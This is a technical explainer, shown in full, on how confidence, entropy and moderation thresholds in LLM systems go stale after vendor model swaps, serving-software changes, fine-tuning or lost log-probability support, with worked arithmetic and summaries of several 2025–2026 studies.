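### When 1% of tokens becomes 2%

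A minimum rule is sensitive because a sentence has many chances to trigger it. If a share p of tokens falls below the threshold, and each does so independently of the others, the share of n-token sentences that trigger a search is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of triggering a search, a 20-token sentence triggers at least one search 18% of the time. If a model change raises the chance per token to 2%, the sentence triggers at least one search 33% of the time.

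| Tokens checked together | Searches at 1% | Searches at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 20 | 18% | 33% |
| 40 | 33% | 55% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% |

Tokens aren't really independent, since uncertain ones tend to cluster, for example in an unfamiliar name that spans several tokens. When p is 1%, a 20-token sentence has 0.2 low-probability tokens on average. If these always came in pairs, 10% of sentences would trigger a search, and 20% would if p doubled. Both rates are lower than they would be with independent tokens, but the number of searches still doubles.

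The same change would barely move average token confidence. If the extra 1% of tokens had fallen from 0.90 to 0.30, the mean log-probability over all the text would drop by 0.011, which lowers the geometric mean by about 1%. An operator watching the average would see little sign that the number of searches had risen by more than 80%.

### DRAGIN: an entropy trigger

Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, argue that a token's probability isn't enough, because some uncertain tokens don't matter. Their system gives each token a score of

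entropy × attention × s

Here, attention is the largest attention weight between the token and any later token, which roughly measures the token's influence on the rest of the text. The factor s is 0 for common function words such as "the" and 1 for all other words. If any token scores above the threshold, the system cuts the text at that point, builds a query from the earlier words with the highest attention weights, and has the model continue with the search results in its prompt.

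One token can still trigger this rule, so the arithmetic above applies, though leaving out function words means fewer tokens can trigger it. An update can move the score by changing either the entropy or the attention weights.

Su and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.3 to 1.0 with Llama-2-13B-Chat on HotpotQA, another set of multi-step questions. The share of exactly correct answers stayed between 29.3% and 30.4%, and they conclude the method isn't very sensitive to its threshold. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one dataset and covers only accuracy. They also note that the system searches less often as the threshold rises, so a stale threshold could still change the cost of running the system.

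Their counts of searches per question differ much more between models for FLARE than for DRAGIN:

| Method and dataset | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE, HotpotQA | 3.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| FLARE, IIRC (reading comprehension) | 5.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| DRAGIN, HotpotQA | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| DRAGIN, IIRC | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.1 |

On IIRC, FLARE searched 16 times as often with one 13-billion-parameter chat model as with another. This suggests that the search rate on one model poorly predicts the rate on another. However, the settings may also have differed between models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the model at a fixed threshold.

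*Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds a component that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether entropy will cross the threshold within the next few tokens, so the search can start early. The paper recommends a higher threshold when speed matters most and a lower one when quality matters most. After a model update, both the threshold and the predictor could be out of date.

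### Accumulated entropy and longer reasoning

The clearest evidence that entropy thresholds depend on the model comes from a system that chooses how much the model should reason. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should LLMs Reason?*, have the model begin its answer normally and record the entropy of the first 64 tokens. They compute the total entropy, whether it tends to rise or fall, and how much it jumps from one token to the next. The system then picks one of three modes:

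- step-by-step reasoning, if entropy falls clearly relative to its jumpiness
- a direct answer with no explanation, if entropy rises clearly, or if it rises at all and the total exceeds a threshold
- an ordinary answer in all other cases

High uncertainty makes this system use less compute, the opposite of its effect in a cascade or retrieval trigger. The researchers found that long reasoning seldom helped when a model started out very uncertain and stayed that way. If an update raises this model's entropies, the system will therefore use less compute.

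They tuned the threshold on total entropy by hand for each of seven models:

| Model | Threshold | Average entropy per token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 32 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 39 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20 | 0.31 |

The last three models write much longer answers than the others. In a comparison of four models, Qwen3-4B also had the lowest entropy on nearly every benchmark, so it would probably almost never reach a threshold of 32. Xia and colleagues warn that their hand-tuned values "may not transfer to a new model".

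An unreachable threshold may do little damage in this system, because the trend still determines most routing decisions. Removing the total-entropy condition raised token use by 4% to 11% on four models and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

For an unseen model, they set the threshold without any correct answers:

1. Take 50 sample queries from each of several datasets and record the entropy of the first 64 tokens of each answer.
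2. For each dataset, average the total entropy and the trend.
3. Count the datasets whose average trend is downward, and call this number M.
4. Sort the datasets by average total entropy, from lowest to highest, and use the M-th value, rounded down.

Suppose five datasets have average totals of 12, 18, 25, 33 and 41, and entropy tends to fall in three of them. The threshold is then 25. An operator with only one kind of query would get that sample's average total as the threshold, so the procedure needs varied data to work as intended.

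Across all seven models, this threshold's accuracy was within one percentage point of the hand-tuned threshold's, and it used at most about 6% more tokens. But those accuracy figures are inflated, because whenever the system chose a longer mode, it also wrote a direct answer, and the evaluation used the answer key to pick the better of the two. This favors any threshold that sends fewer queries straight to a direct answer, since those queries get only one attempt.

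A simpler version, which picks one mode for a whole dataset, did not have this help. On Llama-3.2-3B, the two thresholds gave almost the same accuracy, 59.9% and 60.0%, but the automatic one used 29% more tokens. A few hundred unlabelled samples were enough to preserve accuracy there, but not to keep token use as low.

### Too many searches and too few

A retrieval trigger that fires too often wastes time, because each search interrupts the model and makes it process a new prompt. It also adds irrelevant text to the prompt. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, text-davinci-003 got 72.9% of StrategyQA questions right without retrieval and 71.0% when it searched for every sentence. FLARE reached 77.3% by searching selectively, but its accuracy fell once it searched for more than half of the sentences. By the formula above, the model would search for 46% of 20-token sentences if 3% of tokens fell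 below the threshold, and for 71% if 6% did. On the multi-step questions, accuracy levelled off rather than fell once FLARE searched for more than 60% of sentences, so the extra searches there would mostly be wasted.

A trigger that fires too rarely leaves wrong answers unchecked. On the same multi-step questions, the model got 28.2% right without retrieval and 51.0% with FLARE, and a threshold that is too low for a newly overconfident model loses part of that gain. Errors can also spread within an answer, because FLARE never rechecks a sentence it has accepted and the model writes every later sentence with the accepted text in its prompt.

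## Vendor changes to the model and its serving software

A team that runs a model on its own machines decides when to change it, but when a team uses a vendor's API, the vendor decides. The vendor can replace the model, change the software that runs it, or stop returning the scores the threshold depends on. Vendors announce only some of these changes.

### Snapshots, aliases and retirements

A dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, is one fixed version of a model. An alias, such as gpt-4o, is a name that the vendor can point at a different snapshot. If an operator tunes a threshold on an alias and the vendor then switches the snapshot, the threshold can be out of date even though the operator's code hasn't changed.

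OpenAI's *Changelog* records several such moves. On January 13, 2026, OpenAI pointed the aliases of two small audio models at snapshots from December 2025, and told customers who needed the previous version to request it by its dated name. Another alias, chat-latest, points to the model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI released six versions under that name between May 5 and November 24, 2026, or about one every six weeks. It recommends other models for production use.

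Operators can avoid this by pinning a snapshot, which means requesting it by its dated name. In 2023, OpenAI promised that it "won't make changes that impact the outputs" of a pinned model, according to a post in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. The promise covers one snapshot at a time. A copy of OpenAI's API reference hosted by Apidog, a company that makes API tools, classes changes in model behavior between snapshots as backwards-compatible, so an update that ruins a threshold would not count as a breaking change.

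Some newer models seem to have no dated name to pin. OpenAI's list of model names gives a dated version next to GPT-5.5 but none next to the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's reference page for a model released in September 2026, lists the undated name as the default snapshot. An undated name may be just as stable, but what OpenAI serves under it can also change. On September 25, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how both models encode images, without changing their names. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Any threshold tuned on image questions in those three days would need rechecking too.

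Pinned snapshots also expire. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, at least three months for specialized variants, and possibly only two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires it to move faster. It retires fine-tuned models along with their base models. GPT-5.4 nano, the small model in one of Burleigh's cascades, shuts down on April 1, 2027, and OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as its replacement. Burleigh's threshold of 0.80 for that cascade will then have to be refitted to another model's scores.

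Notice of a model's shutdown can be shorter than six months. OpenAI's notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 was dated October 14, 2026, and both models shut down three months later, on January 14, 2027. Switching from a dated snapshot to its alias doesn't necessarily avoid a shutdown. In the forum thread *Clarification needed*, a developer asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would outlive its August 2025 snapshot. In November 2026, OpenAI's retirement page listed both for shutdown on the same day.

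A model shutdown produces an error, but after an automatic upgrade the system keeps receiving answers and scores from a different model. According to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker from Change Radar, Microsoft scheduled standard GPT-4o deployments on its Azure cloud for retirement on March 31, 2026, with automatic upgrades from March 9.

### Changes to the serving software

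A vendor can also change the software or hardware that runs a model without changing the model. On February 3, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had optimized this software and hardware, called the inference stack, so that GPT-5.2 ran about 40% faster with the same weights (the learned numbers inside the model). The outputs should be nearly the same, but faster code may add numbers in a different order or round them differently, which can shift the log-probabilities slightly. On July 30, OpenAI replaced its priority service with a new Fast mode and automatically moved requests tagged "priority" to it. It described this change as backward compatible.

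Faults in the serving software can do more damage. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's responses. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A fault that affects only some requests is hard to see in an average. If the acceptance rate on the affected 16% fell from 70% to 50%, the overall rate would drop by only 3.2 percentage points.

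### Tracking changes with a one-token prompt

How often do vendors change a model without telling anyone? Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a test cheap enough to run every hour. It works like this:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" and request a single token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Vendors that support this return between 5 and 20 of them.
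2. Repeat to collect N samples, and collect another N at a later time.
3. If a token is missing from one sample's list, give it the lowest log-probability on that list, because its true value can't be higher.
4. Average each token's log-probability over the old samples and over the new ones.
5. Compute S, the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
6. Shuffle all 2N samples into two random groups, recompute S, and repeat many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the real one.

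For m tokens with old and new averages aᵢ and bᵢ, step 5 is

S = (1/m) · Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Suppose three tokens had average log-probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 last week, and −0.55, −1.10 and −3.15 today. The absolute differences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, so S is 0.10. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give an S at least that large, the p-value is 0.003, and random variation is an unlikely explanation.

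Step 6 is a permutation test. It is necessary because log-probabilities vary slightly between requests even when nothing has changed, so a simple equality check would raise an alarm every time.

A prompt as uninformative as "x" works because most updates alter weights throughout the model, which affects its response to almost any input. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts, and the longest, at 33 tokens, improved detection by only about one percentage point.

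They tested the method on 290 copies of five small open-weight models, which they had altered by fine-tuning for 1 to 512 steps, deleting weights or adding random noise. Each test compared ten samples from the original with ten from a copy. The AUROC (AUC in the table below), which here measures how well S separates altered copies from the original, was 0.915.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
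| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token responses | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices. The $0.14 a year pays for one request an hour, so collecting ten new samples takes ten hours.

The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on to its weights, was harder to detect because each step changes the model much less. On one model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one ordinary step. None of the altered copies was quantized or had a new system prompt, so the evidence that the method detects those changes is indirect.

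### What the tracking found

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 real endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint here is one model as served by one provider. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints over 42.8 endpoint-years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. That is an average of one every 14 months for each endpoint.

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year |
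|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0.0 |

All but three of the changes affected open-weight models. Anyone can download and keep those weights, but a company that hosts the model can still change which version it runs or how it runs it. No changes turned up in OpenAI's 6.9 endpoint-years, which is probably not luck, since the average rate would have produced about six. But OpenAI's models can be less stable on other hosts, and one of the two changes on Azure was to GPT-4o.

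There is no ground truth for these numbers. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so subtler updates probably went uncounted. But two of the 37 changes occurred on free endpoints whose paid versions also changed, so those events were counted twice.

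The method also can't identify what changed. On one Chutes endpoint, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. The researchers attributed this to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. A threshold on probabilities might well have kept working after that change. An alert therefore doesn't establish that the threshold has failed, but it is a reason to rescore some real queries.

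Providers can make this kind of tracking harder, intentionally or not. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models. One-token requests still worked on OpenAI's own API.

### Detecting changes without log-probabilities

Most endpoints don't return log-probabilities, so B3IT, the follow-up method by Chauvin and colleagues, uses only the text they return. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two first tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely.

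The method samples at temperature 0, or as low as the API allows, because low temperatures magnify small differences between tokens that were tied. Dividing the logits by a temperature T makes the odds between two tokens e^(gap/T), where the gap is the difference between their logits. If an update opens a gap of 0.01 between two tied tokens, the favored token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.01 it rises to 73%, and closer to 0 it approaches 100%. For an ordinary prompt with one clear favorite, a low temperature hides small changes, because the model gives the same token before and after the update.

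Limited numerical precision and run-to-run variation make exact ties between tokens fairly common in practice, though in theory they should almost never happen. The researchers find border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that give more than one answer. They sample each of these 50 times to record how often each token comes up. Later, they take three new samples for each of five border inputs and compare them with the earlier ones. They need several inputs because two equally likely tokens will give the same result three times in a row a quarter of the time.

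On altered copies of nine open-weight models, B3IT had an AUC of 0.90 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method had an AUC of 0.61 at that price. B3IT costs more than tracking log-probabilities, but it works on many more endpoints. The researchers surveyed 131 inexpensive endpoints and found at least one border input on 78% of them.

They also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. That is a much higher rate than in the earlier study, though the period was short and the endpoints and detection rule were different. A public record confirms one of the 8. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with twice as many parameters. Chauvin points out in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that Together AI announced this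 publicly. But a program that kept requesting the old name would have received answers from a different model.

Chauvin wants providers to disclose every change to models or infrastructure so that customers can check whether it affects them, but doesn't object to small changes as such.

### When the same field holds a different number

An update to the serving software can change the reported confidence scores even when the model's behavior stays the same. The user guide for vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, lists such a change between V0 and its successor, V1. By default, V1 returns log-probabilities from the model's raw output, before it applies temperature or repetition penalties. After the upgrade, a system gets a field with the same name and format but different numbers.

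Suppose a model answers a two-option question at temperature 0.7, and the raw probability of its answer is 0.80. That probability corresponds to a logit gap of 1.386. Dividing the gap by 0.7 widens it to 1.980, which gives a probability of 0.88. If the old software reported the score after applying temperature, switching to V1 lowers the score from 0.88 to 0.80, and a threshold of 0.85 rejects an answer it used to accept.

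| Raw score (V1 default) | Score after temperature 0.7 | Passes 0.85 before the upgrade? | Passes 0.85 after it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.83 | No | No |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| 0.84 | 0.91 | Yes | No |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | Yes | Yes |

With two options, this is purely a scale shift, and an operator who knows the temperature can correct it exactly. The 0.85 threshold becomes 0.77 on the raw scale. The shift is about as large as in the earlier example, where dividing the logits by 1.5 raised the escalation rate from 30% to 45%.

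Scores for longer answers are harder to correct. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, so removing it affects some answers more than others and can change how they rank. The operator then has to refit the threshold or go back to the old kind of score. V1 allows the latter through its logprobs-mode setting, which offers raw or processed log-probabilities and raw or processed logits.

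The processed setting also includes top-k and top-p, two rules that stop the model from choosing unlikely tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, a top-p of 0.8 removes the third and rescales the others, so the first token's probability rises to 0.71. The two logit settings return values on a different scale. Unlike log-probabilities, logits can be above zero, so a rule that accepts any answer scoring above −0.2 might accept nearly everything.

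One clear advantage of setting a threshold on raw scores is that the probability reported for a given token stays the same if someone later changes the temperature, which would rescale processed scores.

A change tracker could easily miss this upgrade, because raw and processed log-probabilities are identical at temperature 1 with no penalties or other filters. A tracker that sends its prompt with those settings would detect no change, even though all the scores would shift in a system that runs at temperature 0.7.

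### Run-to-run variation

The same request can get a slightly different score each time, even at the same temperature. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, each token's log-probability fluctuated around a steady average. They describe two causes. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. Requests may also go to different kinds of hardware. Chauvin and colleagues note that Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab have proposed software that fixes the first cause by producing results that don't depend on the batch.

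This variation changes a decision only when the score is near the threshold. If an answer's log-probability varies by 0.02 in either direction, a score of 0.80 can come back anywhere from 0.784 to 0.816. A system with a threshold of 0.80 would then accept the answer on some runs and escalate it on others. Across many queries, crossings in the two directions roughly cancel, so the acceptance rate stays about the same. Moving to new hardware can shift the average score, and then most crossings go in one direction. The difference between platforms is consistent enough that other researchers have used it to identify the hardware a model runs on.

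When a model writes free text, a tiny fluctuation can change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks. If it does, the rest of the answer changes too, and the score belongs to a different answer. The border inputs show that this can happen even at temperature 0. Chauvin and colleagues also found that many endpoints behave differently at exactly 0 than at temperatures just above it, perhaps because the serving software has special rules for 0. Even a change from 0 to 0.01 may therefore have a noticeable effect.

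### When log-probabilities disappear

A threshold on log-probabilities requires a vendor that returns them, and most don't. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues requested log-probabilities from every OpenRouter endpoint they could reach, and 164 of 710 (23%) returned them.

Of the providers that complied, Fireworks and Azure returned the top 5 tokens, xAI returned 8, and the others returned 20. The number of tokens returned changes the entropy that a trigger computes. In the earlier example of a token with probability 0.5 and 100 equal alternatives, the full entropy was 3.0, but a sum over only the top 20 tokens gives 0.85, and a sum over the top 5 gives 0.45. An entropy trigger with a threshold of 0.6 would start a search with 20 tokens but not with 5, even though the model's probabilities are the same in both cases.

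Newer models are less likely to return log-probabilities. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it told customers that the model supports neither log-probabilities nor custom temperatures. Support varies within the GPT-5 series. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, but requests to some other GPT-5 models failed with an error message that reasoning models don't support them. Reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6.1 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, so that model may not return log-probabilities either.

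The older models that do return log-probabilities are being retired. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both in the tracking study, shut down in January 2027. OpenAI recommends replacing them with GPT-6 Luna, a reasoning model. An operator who follows this advice should first check that the new model returns a score at all. Anthropic's models aren't an alternative here because, as Burleigh noted, Anthropic doesn't expose log-probabilities to outside developers.

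When a score is missing, an error message is better than a successful response without the field, because somebody will look into the error. Gateways make the missing field more likely. OpenRouter removes certain settings from a request before forwarding it to a provider that doesn't support them, so that requests still work when they fall back to another model. The settings it lists for GPT-5.6 don't include log-probabilities, but a gateway that treated them the same way would return an answer without a score.

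What happens next depends on the default value in the operator's own code:

- If a missing score becomes 0, the system escalates every query. At the Claude prices used earlier, the cost rises from $4.49 to $11.13 per thousand queries, which is more than using the large model alone.
- If a missing score becomes 1, the system accepts every answer, and the accepted error rate rises to the small model's overall error rate.
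- If the code adds up an empty list of log-probabilities, the total is 0. Since e⁰ = 1, the missing data turns into complete certainty.

The third case is the most dangerous because a programmer who never thought about missing scores may have written it by accident.

Missing scores are easy to notice when every score is missing, because the acceptance rate goes to 0% or 100%, but much harder to notice when a gateway spreads requests over several providers. If 10% of queries go to an endpoint without log-probabilities and missing scores default to 1, the acceptance rate rises only from 70% to 73%. Logging the share of responses without a score would reveal the cause immediately.

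### Moderation scores

OpenAI's free moderation service checks text and images for harmful content. It returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category, such as harassment or violence. OpenAI plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously and warns that custom policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time".

Customers who rely on the flag use OpenAI's cut-off, which OpenAI can adjust when it changes the model. Customers who set their own cut-offs have to adjust them themselves, and they can't tell from the service's model name, omni-moderation-latest, when an upgrade has happened. They also can't derive a cut-off from the meaning of the score. An older version of the documentation, quoted in a post in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, warned against interpreting the scores as probabilities. Customers therefore have to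 set the cut-off using labelled examples, whose scores depend on the model version that produced them.

Missing data can look like a valid score here too. The service can check for harassment only in text, so an image sent without text gets a harassment score of 0, the same as a perfectly harmless message.

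## New versions, fine-tuning and distillation

When a vendor retires a model, customers have to move to one with different weights. Teams that run their own models also change the weights when they fine-tune on new data or distill a larger model into a smaller one. In each case, the new model can give the same answers as the old one but with different confidence scores.

### Same answer, different margin

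A model answers a multiple-choice question by picking the option with the largest logit, and its confidence depends on how far that logit is above the others. With two options, a gap of 0.5 between the logits gives a score of 0.62, a gap of 1.4 gives 0.80, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Further training can move the score anywhere in this range without changing the answer, so an accuracy test won't detect the shift.

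The usual training loss falls as the gap widens between the correct answer's score and the others. For each question, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.95 lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.05, even though the model already had the answer right. Fine-tuning also changes weights that many tasks share. The loss doesn't constrain the gaps on tasks outside the new training data, so scores on those tasks can become sharper or flatter.

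OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave an early example from preference training, which adjusts a model toward responses that people rate highly. The probabilities GPT-4 assigned to answer options closely matched its accuracy on part of MMLU before this training, but much less closely afterwards. One workaround was to ask the model to state its confidence. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence can outperform token probabilities in some settings (cited in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, *Act or Escalate?*, 2026).

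Later results don't show that this kind of training always ruins calibration. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, gave the same chemistry questions to 12 commercial and open-weight models and asked each for its confidence. Five of them show how much the results vary:

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3% | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 0.802 |
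| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% | 0.984 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9% | 0.997 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.8% | 0.838 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was almost perfectly calibrated on these questions. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points and average confidence by 19, so a threshold tuned on the older version would probably accept many more answers from the newer one. The two Gemini models differ by 10 points in accuracy, but the older one's confidence was already so close to 1 that it could hardly rise.

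### Conformal coverage

The most detailed study of how repeated fine-tuning affects a fixed cut-off is by Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*. They used conformal prediction, a method in which the model returns a set of possible answers instead of one. It works like this:

1. Choose a target, such as 90%.
2. Take n labelled questions and compute −log p for the correct answer to each. A low value means the model gave that answer a high probability.
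3. Sort these values from lowest to highest and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q. With 200 questions, it is the 181st value.
4. For each new question, return every answer whose −log p is at most q.

Conformal coverage is the share of new questions whose set includes the correct answer. If the new questions resemble the labelled ones and the model stays the same, coverage is at least 90% on average. This is because a new question's value is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the sorted list, so it has a 181/201 chance, or just over 90%, of landing in the first 181.

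This guarantee no longer holds once the model changes, because q comes from the old model's probabilities. Suppose q is 1.9, which means the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. For one question, the old model gives A 0.70, B 0.20, C 0.06 and D 0.04, so the set contains A and B. Fine-tuning then sharpens these probabilities to 0.85, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02, so the set contains only A. If the correct answer is B, the model's top answer is wrong both times, so accuracy is the same, but the set no longer contains the correct answer.

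A system could accept an answer only when it is the only one in the set, and escalate the question otherwise. In this example, the system would have escalated the question before the update and returned the wrong answer after it.

### Coverage loss and accuracy loss

Shihab and colleagues fine-tuned five small open-weight models with LoRA on sequences of tasks, one task at a time. Seven sequences used classification or multiple-choice questions. One covered six standard language tests, others moved from general questions to law or medicine, and another used MMLU questions of increasing difficulty. The researchers measured accuracy and coverage throughout, keeping the original cut-offs and a target of 90%.

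| Model | Coverage lost (points) | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 21 | 8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 18 | 6 |
| Llama-3 1B | 18 | 5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 25 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 22 | 4 |

According to the study, coverage fell 3.4 times as much as accuracy on average. That ratio is approximate, since the study's average losses, 20.6 points for coverage and 5.4 for accuracy, give 3.8. In the worst case, Llama-3 8B's coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.61 over five tasks while its accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value.

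Llama-3 8B lost the most coverage but tied for the smallest loss of accuracy. Shihab and colleagues suggest that larger models produce sharper probabilities, so a small change in the weights can change their scores substantially without changing the top answer.

Training methods that protect accuracy did much less for coverage. The researchers tried ten of them on Llama-3 8B with a sequence of law, MMLU and news tasks. The most effective one mixed examples from earlier tasks into each new round of training. It cut the accuracy loss from 8.3 points to 1.7, but coverage still fell by 22.8 points, compared with 33.1 under ordinary fine-tuning.

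The researchers tested what predicts a loss of coverage, using Pythia-1.4B on the six language tests. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance between the old and new values of −log p explained 89% of the variance in coverage changes, and the change in accuracy explained 18%. The 89% is less impressive than it looks, because KS distance and coverage changes would be somewhat related in any data. Coverage can't change by more than the KS distance, for the same reason that the acceptance rate can't. An operator also can't compute this particular distance without labels, because it uses the probability of the correct answer.

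The study's most dramatic result has a similar weakness. After Pythia-1.4B was fine-tuned on SST-2, a test of whether text is positive or negative, its coverage on MNLI fell from 0.87 to 0.34. MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model began with 30% accuracy on this three-way choice, which is no better than guessing, so its accuracy could hardly fall. It also hadn't been trained on MNLI yet, and after that training its coverage was 0.97.

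The same run looks less alarming on SST-2, where the model began with 80% accuracy. Coverage on SST-2 was between 0.89 and 0.91 after five of the six training steps and fell to 0.75 after the other. Average coverage across all six tasks was 0.93 at the end of the run, which is hard to reconcile with the 15-point average loss the study reports for this model and sequence.

The study is a preprint, and it measures prediction sets, not escalation thresholds. A fall in coverage shows that an old cut-off no longer fits the new scores, but not whether an escalation threshold would accept too many answers or too few, or how many accepted answers would be wrong. Still, coverage fell more than accuracy for all five models in every sequence, which is good reason to check a threshold after fine-tuning even if accuracy is stable.

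### How well refitting restored coverage

Shihab and colleagues also compared several repairs on Llama-3 8B after the mixed sequence:

| Repair | Coverage lost (points) |
|---|---|
| Keep the original cut-offs | 33.1 |
| Refit one cut-off on the latest task | 12.8 |
| Rescale each task's probabilities with its own temperature | 11.4 |
| Refit one cut-off on all tasks together | 5.6 |
| Refit a cut-off for each task on 200 examples | 1.8 |
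| Refit a cut-off for each task on 1,000 fresh examples | 1.1 |

The temperature is chosen to minimize the average loss on a task's labelled examples. This improves the probabilities overall but may not put the 90% point in the right place.

A single cut-off for all tasks ensures 90% coverage only across the tasks combined. With two equally common tasks, coverage could be 98% on one and 82% on the other. A cascade that uses one threshold for several types of query has the same problem. Separate cut-offs avoid it, but the system then has to know which task each query belongs to.

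For the per-task repair, the researchers hold out 200 labelled examples per task from all training. After every update, they score these examples with the new model and repeat step 3 above. They can reuse the labels each time, so the main work is collecting them once. Across all five models and seven sequences, the repair reduced the average coverage loss from 20.6 points to about 1.5.

Fewer examples give a less reliable cut-off, as the results for Llama-3 8B show:

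| Labelled examples per task | Coverage lost (points) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 |

These are averages, and a single refit can do worse. The study gives a general bound on the error, which holds with probability 1 − δ for m examples:

error ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

For 200 examples and 95% probability, this comes to 9.6 percentage points. An operator who needs a firm guarantee therefore needs more examples than one who relies on the averages.

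Some of the study's tables are inconsistent. The loss with 1,000 examples is 1.1 points in one and 0.6 in another. Refitting a cut-off can't change the model's answers, yet the accuracy loss after the refit is 8 points in one table and 1.9 in another. These discrepancies don't affect the main comparison much, because the differences between the repairs are far larger, but they are a reason to wait for independent results before relying on the exact figures.

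An eighth sequence, on writing code, was exploratory. The model wrote 32 programs for each problem, and the researchers counted the problem as covered if at least one program that passed the cut-off also passed the problem's tests. Llama-3 8B lost 25 points of coverage by this measure, and refitting reduced the loss to 2. The conformal guarantee doesn't apply here because the programs a model samples aren't comparable to reference solutions.

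A model can also be less useful than before even after its coverage is restored. If it can only guess among three options, it can cover 90% of questions only by returning nearly all the options most of the time. A system that accepts only single-answer sets would then escalate almost everything.

### Answers that a new version gets wrong

Refitting a threshold can't undo changes in the model's answers. Even when a new version is more accurate on average, it usually gets some questions wrong that the old one got right. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) counted these errors, called negative flips, in five updates of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also looked at the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3, but treated it separately because the newer model is much stronger. Every model answered each question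 once, at temperature 0.

| Benchmark | Type of question | Old right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice | 25–29% |
| GPQA | Multiple choice, very hard | 29–47% |
| GSM8K | School math | 3–24% |
| MATH | Competition math | 5–55% |
| HumanEval | Code | 10–25% |
| MBPP | Code | 10–14% |

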